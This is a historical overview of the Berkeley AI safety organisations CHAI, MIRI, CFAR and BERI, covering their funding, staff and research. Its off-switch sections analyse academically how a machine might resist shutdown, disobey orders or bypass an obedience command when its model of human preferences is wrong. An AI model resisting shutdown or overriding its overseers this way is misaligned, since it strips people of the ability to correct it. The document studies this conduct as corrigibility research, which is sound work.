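# The Berkeley AI safety scene, 2016 to 2019: CHAI, MIRI, CFAR and BERI

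## The four organisations and their ties to OpenAI

Between 2016 and 2019, four organisations made Berkeley, California, one of the world's main centres of AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems, especially very capable future ones, from causing serious harm. In 2016 most computer scientists did not yet regard AI safety as a subject of its own. That year's best-known paper on it, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", used the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Alignment is the part of AI safety that deals with this kind of failure, where a machine pursues something other than what people intended. Many people working on alignment in Berkeley were concerned with much more powerful machines, and thought that such a failure in one of them could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They called this kind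 of danger an existential risk.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016. Its head was Stuart Russell, co-author of an AI textbook that more than 1,300 universities use, according to CHAI's *Our People*. Professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students did the center's research.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It was an independent non-profit with no students, and its small staff worked mainly on the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should think and decide.

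The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran four-day workshops on reasoning and decision-making. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on CFAR (Leo and Pablo, 2020). The newest of the four organisations, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), was a charity set up to provide services and grants to existential risk researchers.

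MIRI and CFAR drew many of their people from the rationalist community, a social network that grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. It overlapped with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. Neither group began in Berkeley, and their members took more than a decade to concentrate there. Most of the dates below come from LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area*, a page of the community's own wiki, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

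| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2005 | The Singularity Institute moves to the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 2012 | CFAR begins work |
| February 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI; the charity evaluator GiveWell completes its move from New York to San Francisco |
| June 2013 | MIRI and CFAR take over the third floor of 2030 Addison Street, Berkeley |
| 2015 | OpenAI starts up in San Francisco as a non-profit |
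| August 2016 | CHAI opens |
| February 2017 | BERI incorporates |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy announces a $30 million grant to OpenAI |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy awards MIRI $3.75 million |
| November 2018 | MIRI announces that it will keep new results private by default |
| 2019 | BERI passes its distribution of Jaan Tallinn's money to the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| By November 2019 | MIRI and CFAR have moved to 2036 Bancroft Way, Berkeley |

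### The office on Addison Street

The Singularity Institute moved west in 2005 for better contact with donors and the chance to "cultivate team members and additional collaborators", according to its announcement, which LessWrong quotes. In July 2013 the institute, by then called MIRI, reported that it and CFAR, then its "child organization", had left a much-too-small office on the outskirts of Berkeley for the third floor of 2030 Addison Street, half a block from the Downtown Berkeley railway station and two blocks from the campus. MIRI expected the short walk to make it easier to get to know Berkeley's professors and students, and pointed out that the university ranked first in the world in mathematical logic, a field close to its own research.

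Sharing space with CFAR also had practical benefits. Each organisation could use the other's rooms when it needed more space, such as when MIRI held a week-long research workshop, and MIRI hoped that its visitors and CFAR's would benefit from meeting each other. Staff kept irregular hours, and MIRI asked anyone who wanted to visit to write first.

MIRI and CFAR were in the same building for most of the period, but they no longer shared a floor by the time CHAI opened. Civic Intelligence, a website that reproduces American charities' tax returns, lists MIRI on the seventh floor in October 2015 and again a year later (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*), while CFAR filed from Suite 310 (*Center for Applied Rationality*).

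MIRI and CFAR both eventually left Addison Street. In its November 2018 appeal to donors, MIRI (2018) warned of a "likely very large" cost of moving to new spaces within a couple of years, which it left out of its ordinary budget because the amount was hard to predict. CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, signed on 30 October 2019, lists its address as 2036 Bancroft Way, a few blocks south of the old one. Civic Intelligence shows that MIRI signed its return from the same address two weeks later and ticked the box for a change of address since its last filing. The address on a tax form doesn't prove where all the staff worked, but together with the 2018 warning it places MIRI's departure from Addison Street between late November 2018 and mid-November 2019.

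MIRI spent about $230,000 on occupancy in 2018. For 2020, its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, expected office and running costs of about $800,000, just over half of it for rent. But MIRI got little use out of its offices that year. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), it largely moved its operations to more rural areas in March because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and by December it was considering leaving Berkeley permanently.

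### Shared staff and shared funders

Andrew Critch worked for all four organisations. During his mathematics doctorate at Berkeley, he helped found CFAR and SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers. He was an algorithmic trader at Jane Street Capital in New York and a research fellow at MIRI. In autumn 2016 he lectured graduate students on logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. He then founded BERI and became a research scientist at CHAI. In his later LessWrong biography, Critch describes himself as chief executive of a company, Encultured AI, and says he still works at CHAI about one day a week and volunteers for BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

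Critch's career was unusual, but there were other links among the four organisations. Anna Salamon of CFAR sat on MIRI's board, which had five voting members in 2018, and CHAI lists an executive assistant to Russell whom BERI employed. People with ties to more than one organisation could pass on ideas and recruits quickly. These ties also made agreement between two of the organisations weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would have been.

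Most of their money also came from a few sources. The largest funder of AI safety in these years was Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It had grown out of GiveWell and mainly gave away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy paid for CHAI's launch. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes its three-year grant to MIRI, which came to $1.25 million a year, about a third of what MIRI spent in 2018. At CFAR, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for SPARC in 2018 with $560,000 over two years.

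Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to develop Skype, was the other main funder. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists both him and BERI among its largest donors. Timelines Wiki notes that Tallinn funded BERI's grants programme from 2017, so the two sources were not wholly separate. CFAR relied on BERI even more heavily. CFAR's *Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity's future* attributes half of the organisation's roughly $2.2 million in 2018 revenue to general support from BERI. A good part of this was probably Tallinn's money, passed on through BERI.

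MIRI was somewhat more independent than CFAR because the rise in cryptocurrency prices in 2017 made several of its supporters rich. Its revenue rose from $2.4 million in 2016 to $5.9 million in 2017, and its spending rose from $1.8 million in 2016 to just over $6 million in 2019. This independence did not last, as $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million that MIRI had received by December 2020 came from Open Philanthropy.

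### Across the bay

Unlike the four Berkeley organisations, OpenAI worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI, though it also employed safety researchers. Its San Francisco office was a short train ride from Berkeley, and people went back and forth between the two, but some of the ties were more significant than others.

Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor since 2008 and a member of CHAI's faculty, was also a research scientist at OpenAI during 2016 and 2017. He specialised in teaching robots by trial and error and by imitation, so he linked CHAI to OpenAI as a whole more than to its safety researchers. MIRI had less contact with OpenAI. Its November 2016 newsletter, republished by the Future of Life Institute, mentions that MIRI staff attended OpenAI's first unconference, a meeting whose participants set the programme, but this shows little more than that the two groups were acquainted.

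Paul Christiano is the stronger example. He co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" while a doctoral student at Berkeley under the computer scientist Umesh Vazirani. The same MIRI newsletter linked to five of his essays. He finished his doctorate and joined OpenAI in 2017, and later led its language model alignment team. He became one of the main developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer.

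He also kept in touch with people at MIRI. In October 2018 he published a paper on a method called amplification with Dario Amodei, another OpenAI researcher, and Buck Shlegeris, who was on MIRI's staff by that November. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI model. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and the process repeats with harder questions. A year later MIRI (2019) announced that it had hired Evan Hubinger, a former OpenAI intern who planned to work on an unsolved problem in amplification, and Jeremy Schlatter, an engineer who had contributed to OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2. MIRI did not publish all of its research, but its staff and OpenAI's were working on at least some of the same questions.

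The largest financial tie was through the funder, Open Philanthropy. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee the laboratory's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had responded with this much larger proposal.

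The grant to OpenAI was eight times the size of the one MIRI received seven months later for the same length of time, and Open Philanthropy expected the grant to surprise readers. It argued that reducing the risks of AI would matter most if AI capable of transforming society arrived within 20 years. In that case OpenAI would probably have "far more influence over how things play out" than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy valued a place inside such a laboratory more than support for any one line of research, because nobody could plan reliably ten years ahead and a partner on the inside could react to events. It added that it was often reluctant to provide too large a share of an organisation's income, and that OpenAI had other substantial backers. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as broadly as possible, because some breakthroughs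 might need to stay secure, but by 2017 it knew of no clear disagreement that remained.

Open Philanthropy disclosed its conflicts of interest at the foot of the announcement. Dario Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties mattered because the case for the grant depended on technical advice. Open Philanthropy judged that OpenAI and DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, were the two organisations that best met its criteria, a judgement based "in large part" on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. It counted the existing informal relationships between its staff and OpenAI's in the grant's favour because it expected them to help communication. It also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations,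 and it published the connections, though from August 2017 it generally stopped publishing such disclosures for later grants.

Open Philanthropy correctly forecast OpenAI's importance, but it is harder to say what its grant changed. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky concluded that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, but would most likely have had to raise money and create its for-profit arm sooner. Another wondered whether OpenAI would have achieved enough before its funds ran out to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion. The first account fits better with what Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 about OpenAI's other income, though it relies on the memory of Karnofsky, who took the board seat.

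Both Amodeis later became vice-presidents at OpenAI. In late 2020 or early 2021 they left with several colleagues to found Anthropic, a rival AI company. Christiano left around the same time and set up the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit for theoretical work on alignment. In 2024 he became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He returned to the Alignment Research Center as executive director in August 2026 and a month later joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

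## The case for working inside the university: CHAI and BERI

Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI because it wanted AI safety to become an ordinary branch of computer science. The money went to established researchers. Russell's partners at Berkeley were Abbeel, the roboticist Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern of Cornell also took part, as did Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja of the University of Michigan.

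Open Philanthropy expected the centre to give curious students and researchers a place to learn about AI safety, and hoped some would make a career of it. It also expected the centre to let people already working on the subject spend more time on it. New academic centres had also been common in earlier philanthropists' successful efforts to build a field. Russell was a large part of the centre's appeal, because Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was more focused on the dangers of advanced AI.

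At CHAI's launch, Russell said that keeping very capable machines under human control would take "cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions" (TerraSwarm, 2016). But proofs would be of little use if other computer scientists ignored them. Russell (2020) explained in *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* that CHAI sent most of its papers to the most selective general conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics because it did not want its ideas to stay within a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". Its researchers also said openly that they wanted to reduce large-scale risks, hoping this would make it easier for others to publish on the subject and apply for grants.

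One of Critch's results shows what academic standards could add. Researchers at MIRI had conjectured that two programs with limited computing power could cooperate if each could inspect the other, but they had trouble stating this rigorously enough for peer review. Critch began the formal version at MIRI and finished it at CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

CHAI grew quickly. By September 2020 it had nine faculty investigators, about 25 doctoral students and a staff of five. Attendance at its annual workshop rose from 30 in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when the workshop moved online because of the pandemic. A little over half of the 2020 participants said the workshop had led them to significantly change their work. However, CHAI chose its guests from people whom earlier guests had recommended, so they were probably easier to persuade than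 computer scientists in general.

### Open Philanthropy's forecast

Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. His existing funds were much smaller: roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. He had already committed most of it or soon would.

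With the grant, Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast of a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider CHAI's reputation in the field reasonably good.

By August 2018, when the two years were up, CHAI had very probably earned the reputation. Its researchers had published at several leading conferences, and Open Philanthropy later gave it much more money, bringing the total to over $17.1 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. The spending is harder to judge because CHAI's 2020 report has no accounts. The launch grant averaged $1.1 million a year and the Leverhulme money $150,000. To spend $2 million a year, CHAI would have needed about $740,000 a year from other donors, or would have had to spend its grants early.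 It may have done either, so the forecast as a whole remains unresolved.

### The off-switch game

CHAI's research began with a criticism of how engineers usually build AI. In what Russell calls the standard model, designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. Russell uses social media as an example of the harm this can do, saying that systems built to maximise users' engagement have pushed people towards extremes. CHAI's alternative was the assistance game, in which a machine is designed to serve a person's preferences without being told exactly what they are, and uses the person's behaviour as evidence of those preferences.

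In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used this idea to study whether a machine would let people turn it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist even without a built-in instinct for self-preservation, since, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

In the game, a machine considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing human control. It can propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the machine off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

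Suppose the machine thinks the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once yields an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A person who always judges correctly would allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad, so deferring yields an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine does better by leaving its off switch alone, even though it thinks the action is more likely to help than to harm.

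Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the person always judges correctly, the machine never loses by deferring, and it gains whenever it believes that the action could turn out either good or bad. They measured its incentive to defer as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is the action's value to the person, π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value, and E stands for the average over the machine's beliefs. The first term is the value of deferring, and the second is the value of the better alternative, acting at once or switching off. In the example Δ is 6 − 2 = 4.

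But people make mistakes. If the person errs with probability p, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p. Deferring then yields 6(1 − p) − 4p = 6 − 10p, which is more than 2 only when p is below 0.4, the machine's own chance of being wrong about the action. If the machine were 99% sure that the action was good, with the same stakes, it would defer only to someone who erred less than 1% of the time.

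Sometimes people would want this behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and thought it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But the same reasoning would lead an overconfident machine to overrule a competent adult. Designers cannot fix this by making the machine as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use. In the paper's calculations, the machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and encouraging it to defer reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

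The model covers a single decision, and the person's choice is the machine's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

In the next paper, *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a machine that receives a series of orders and uses them to estimate what the person values. They proved that if people sometimes give poor orders, the best such machine will sometimes disobey and will do better on average than one that always obeys. In their simulations, it disobeyed more as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were actually best.

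That result depends on the machine having the right model of human preferences. When Milli and colleagues left something the person cared about out of the model, the machine disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant considerations made the machine more obedient, and it still did well. They therefore advised designers to err toward a more complex model and toward obedience. They also suggested a trial period, ten orders long in their simulations, in which the machine obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain the orders, and after which it keeps obeying if the model can't.

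### When the machine's model is wrong

The main objection to CHAI's approach came from MIRI-funded research. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey argued that an off switch matters most when the designers have made a mistake, and that a mistake in the machine's model of human preferences can remove its reason to accept shutdown.

In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the machine counts the possible loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. In half of those cases, 5% of the total, it does 50 points of damage, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the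 person does.

Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty machine expects to do good by ignoring it. If the designers instead hard-wire the machine to obey the command, the person can get an average of 0.9. Even then, the machine will bypass the point where the command takes effect if it finds a way. Carey preferred to rely on one small component that engineers could verify, since they were unlikely to get every part of a machine's beliefs right. Carey also considered the trial period and argued that a machine protected against some kinds of modelling error would still be vulnerable to the others.

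CHAI largely accepted this. Russell's 2020 report acknowledged that a machine that wrongly believed it knew human preferences perfectly could still resist shutdown. It defended the paper as having "taken a bite out of" the problem and made the assumptions explicit, so that researchers could argue about them one at a time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) also cited Carey's result in its survey of research on existential risk. The report's defence of the paper's scientific value is fair, and Carey's own analysis built on CHAI's models. But it leaves the practical problem open, and in 2020 CHAI was still asking whether some very broad set of starting assumptions about preferences could solve it.

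Other researchers kept working on the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx programme, extended the results to any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considered cases in which the players cannot see everything relevant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analysed a difficulty in learning goals by observation. If an action suits two goals equally well, a machine that sees a person choose it may still be unsure which goal the person has, even if the person is perfectly rational.

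Russell took the argument to a wider public in *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019. The book explains why fixed objectives are dangerous and proposes machines that stay uncertain about what people want. Three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, praised it, including Judea Pearl, who said it had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns". Russell also put the new model into the 2020 edition of his textbook, which brought it to students who had never looked for a course on AI safety. Changing what engineers built was harder, and in a report a year after the book, Russell predicted that most of the field would keep the standard model until it saw convincing evidence that the new one could replace it in practice.

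### University bureaucracy and BERI

Working inside a university also had a practical drawback. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) describes an impression that academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. Critch set up BERI to provide that help from outside. The Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) records its first grant, $14,838 towards the $50,000 Critch had requested, which was all the money the fund had at the time. The fund thought a charity independent of any university could serve several research groups and move faster than a university.

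CHAI held its first workshop in May 2017. It had arranged the event at short notice and outside business hours, and no university staff were available to help with the setup, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI also lent CHAI a web developer, who took over the website from Smitha Milli, lead author on "Should Robots be Obedient?". Milli reported that the developer usually finished requests the same day, which left her more time for research.

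In its 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI said it wanted to hire a machine learning engineer, a Python programmer, an illustrator, an event coordinator and someone to format papers, all on contract. It would normally try people out on small projects for about two months before offering them larger ones, and it expected to try several people for some roles. BERI could hire this way with far less paperwork than a university.

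The proposal also argued that young academics gain little from writing reliable software or reproducing other people's results, because they advance by publishing papers. A contractor who hopes to work in industry can gain a good deal from the same work.

BERI asked for $403,890 over 18 months, with $162,490 for its core operations and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI. It offered to take on more work for another $245,810. At the time it had about $50,000 available, including pledges and a $5,000 loan, and its executive director was a volunteer who wanted to spend at most one day a week on it. BERI had little evidence to support its request. It admitted that it had no robust track record yet, and its testimonials came from people it had helped or hoped to work with. Open Philanthropy granted the $403,890 in July 2017.

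In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave BERI another $250,000, this time to hire machine learning engineers for CHAI, after professors and students had suggested that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. It then gave $705,000 over two years, which included a year of support for machine learning researchers. With the earlier grant, the total came to about $1.36 million, roughly a quarter of what Open Philanthropy had given the university to launch CHAI. Open Philanthropy already funded CHAI directly, so its decision to send such a large sum through BERI suggests that the university's slowness was a real constraint.

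### BERI's grants to other organisations

BERI soon began making grants as well. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates the grants programme to September 2017, when BERI announced $100,000 each for MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. That December, Jaan Tallinn donated about $5 million to the programme, more than ten times what BERI had requested from Open Philanthropy that summer.

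| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | One of the programme's first two grants |
| December 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Year-end fundraiser |
| December 2017 | CFAR | $100,000 | Grant |
| January 2018 | CFAR | $800,000 | General support, to help it buy a permanent venue |
| February or March 2018 | CFAR | $100,000 | Development of a new version of LessWrong |

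CFAR thus received $1 million in about four months. Critch, who ran BERI, had helped found CFAR and worked at MIRI, so he was well placed to judge both organisations but not disinterested. In January 2018 BERI set up a separate body, the BERI Support Fund, to increase oversight of its grants.

In August 2019 BERI announced that it would stop distributing Tallinn's money to charities and hand the work to one or more separate teams. Critch would oversee the transfer and would probably keep advising Tallinn independently. BERI had started as a small service for researchers, and it probably gave up this work because choosing which charities to fund was a different job that needed its own staff and safeguards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began that year with about $2 million from BERI's programme. BERI returned to focusing on university research groups and later became one of the new fund's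 grantees.

### Students, staff and the two organisations in 2026

Several of CHAI's early students became professors. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of "The Off-Switch Game", accepted a post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As far as CHAI knew, he was the first person a major university had hired as faculty after a job talk about the risks of misaligned AI. Jaime Fernández Fisac went to Princeton and Dorsa Sadigh to Stanford, where she became co-director of its AI safety centre.

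Others left academia. Rohin Shah joined DeepMind as a research scientist. At CHAI he had started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly summary of new research that had more than 1,700 subscribers by 2020. Adam Gleave showed in his doctoral research that AI systems that seem reliable can fail against an opponent designed to exploit their weaknesses, even though the opponent's behaviour looks random. CHAI lists him as the founder of FAR AI.

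Some of these people would probably have done well anywhere, and CHAI chose whom to feature in its reports. Sadigh, for example, came from another Berkeley laboratory and connected with CHAI by collaborating with Dragan. Shah and Fisac are better evidence for Open Philanthropy's theory. Shah was studying programming language theory before he switched to AI safety and joined CHAI in 2017. Fisac's interest began with a course on human-compatible AI that Russell taught in 2016.

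CHAI is still at Berkeley in 2026, with Russell among its faculty. In *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, Russell (2023) described it as part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab and dependent on donations, much as it had been in 2020. Its research now also covers news recommendation systems and AI regulation.

BERI has expanded far beyond its original purpose. Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. In April 2026, BERI reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and over $8.26 million in grants for 2025. It was looking for a deputy director who could eventually take over and a part-time research assistant for Fisac's lab at Princeton.

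## The case for independent research and selective training: MIRI and CFAR

MIRI thought that ordinary machine learning research could not yet make very capable AI safe, because nobody understood the basic concepts well enough. Researchers spoke of "aiming" a powerful machine at a goal, but they could not say precisely what that meant for a machine that reasons about the whole world, including itself. MIRI (2018) called its work on such problems deconfusion. Nate Soares, its executive director, defined this as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 when they tried to subtract it from both sides of an equation. A student today can learn the concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

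Deconfusion was the purpose of agent foundations, the mathematical research on ideal reasoning that MIRI had set out in 2014. Soares hoped its theorems would give future developers a clear view of the problem, though he did not expect the theorems to show engineers how to build a safe machine. Salamon, by then CFAR's president, said that without the idea of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

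MIRI (2016) argued that its part of the problem was the worst fit for academic and industry incentives, and that almost nobody else would work on it. Soares also believed that new concepts often come from small communities. Michael Faraday, for example, filled hundreds of pages with intuitions about electromagnetism before James Clerk Maxwell put them into a few equations that other scientists could use. But this success story was chosen in hindsight, and historians write much less about small groups whose intuitions led nowhere.

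Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, quoted an email in which Yudkowsky described what progress looked like at this stage. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had proposed a way to make a machine indifferent to whether anyone switched it off. The proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky counted it as progress because anyone who knew about it would realise that the off switch was an unsolved problem.

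### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result of the period concerned mathematical facts that a reasoner has not had time to work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of pi as an example. Someone who has not computed the digit might sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7, but standard probability theory does not allow this. It requires that if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, basic arithmetic implies that it is, so a reasoner who follows the theory must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, and must therefore already know every digit.

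Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this requirement with a weaker one, which they explained with a stock market analogy. A share pays $1 if the digit is a 7 and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. If the reasoner set the price at 30 cents for one distant digit after another, a trader could keep selling it shares and would have to pay out $1 on about one in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents a share.

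The logical induction criterion rules this out. It requires that no trader who risks a limited amount of money, and whose strategy a computer can run efficiently, can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's prices. The price for distant digits must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict them. Once a proof shows what a digit is, the price of its share moves towards $1 or zero.

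Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that any reasoner that meets it has many other good properties. Such a reasoner learns that two statements cannot both be true, often long before it can check either. It also forms accurate beliefs about its own beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. Researchers at MIRI already had one simple method for respecting logical relationships and another for learning statistical patterns, such as the frequency of 7s, but were surprised that the two did not fit together. Garrabrant developed logical induction while trying to do both at once.

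The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it has no way of choosing which questions to work on. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, with only weak bounds on how long that takes. They ensure sensible odds for digits far enough along, but not for a specific digit such as the 87,653rd. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

The result gave the theory a definite standard where it had lacked one, and MIRI's *New paper* (2016) suggested how this might eventually help with alignment. A machine that learns preferences by watching people should not conclude that someone who makes a losing chess move wanted to lose. To avoid this, it needs to model the player as someone who has not worked out all the consequences of the move. CHAI's assistance games faced the same difficulty, but logical induction was still a long way from solving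 it in practice.

### The machine learning agenda

In May 2016 MIRI announced a second research agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", led by Jessica Taylor. The agenda assumed that very capable AI would resemble the machine learning systems of the day and aimed to make such systems tolerate errors and pursue the right goals. MIRI planned to spend about half of its research effort on it. In its review of 2016, MIRI (2017) rated its progress on error tolerance as limited and on specifying goals as weak to modest, both below its forecasts. It rated its progress on logical uncertainty as sizable.

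MIRI was in regular contact with other researchers that year. It ran a month-long colloquium in Berkeley with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which included eighteen talks and three weekend workshops. The speakers included Christiano as well as Russell and Selman, who were about to launch CHAI. MIRI and Russell won a $75,000 grant for a joint project on machines that accept correction, but they cancelled the project because they could not fill the postdoctoral position in time. Two papers with MIRI co-authors appeared at a leading AI conference. But Soares came to regard the time spent drafting papers and proposals as one of MIRI's main mistakes of 2016, and MIRI planned to write fewer papers the next year.

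### Open Philanthropy's reviews and grants

Before deciding on its first grant to MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Two of its four technical advisers read each of the four papers, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The fifth result, logical induction, was unpublished and MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it.

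Reviewers mostly found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper on computer-checked proofs about systems that reason about themselves, which one reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led within 20 years to AI that could transform society.

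Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. Because of its "strong reservations", it gave $500,000 instead, part of it as compensation for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. It was unsure of its verdict, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was generally the most optimistic about MIRI. It also valued MIRI's early writing on alignment, which went back to at least 2001, and thought the grant would bring more people and more varied ideas into the field. But it thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment.

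MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have enough time to discuss the work with its researchers. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against its research, but a funder also had no quick way to judge it.

In his reply, Soares accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that neither of two papers on logical uncertainty was compelling alone, but said they were interesting because trying to combine them had led to logical induction. One reviewer preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training method's tendency to overestimate how much reward actions will bring. Soares also thought this was good research, but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI's help.

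He traced the remaining disagreement to two questions that reading five papers could not settle. He thought that without a principled understanding of how smarter-than-human AI reasoned, aligning it would be much harder than the advisers expected. He also gave basic research a better chance than they did of changing which kind of AI came first.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a larger grant, of $3.75 million, in October 2017, largely because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but thought there was now a more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

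In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2.65 million over two years. Open Philanthropy (2019) saw the pros and cons much as before and used a committee's combined judgements to set the amount. In April 2020 it granted a further $7.7 million over two years, including $1.46 million from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. MIRI (2020) calculated that Open Philanthropy would now cover about 60% of MIRI's predicted budget. MIRI had explained in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that Open Philanthropy usually preferred to provide no more than half of an organisation's budget, partly to keep the organisation independent. The four grants came to about $14.6 million.

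### The new research of 2017

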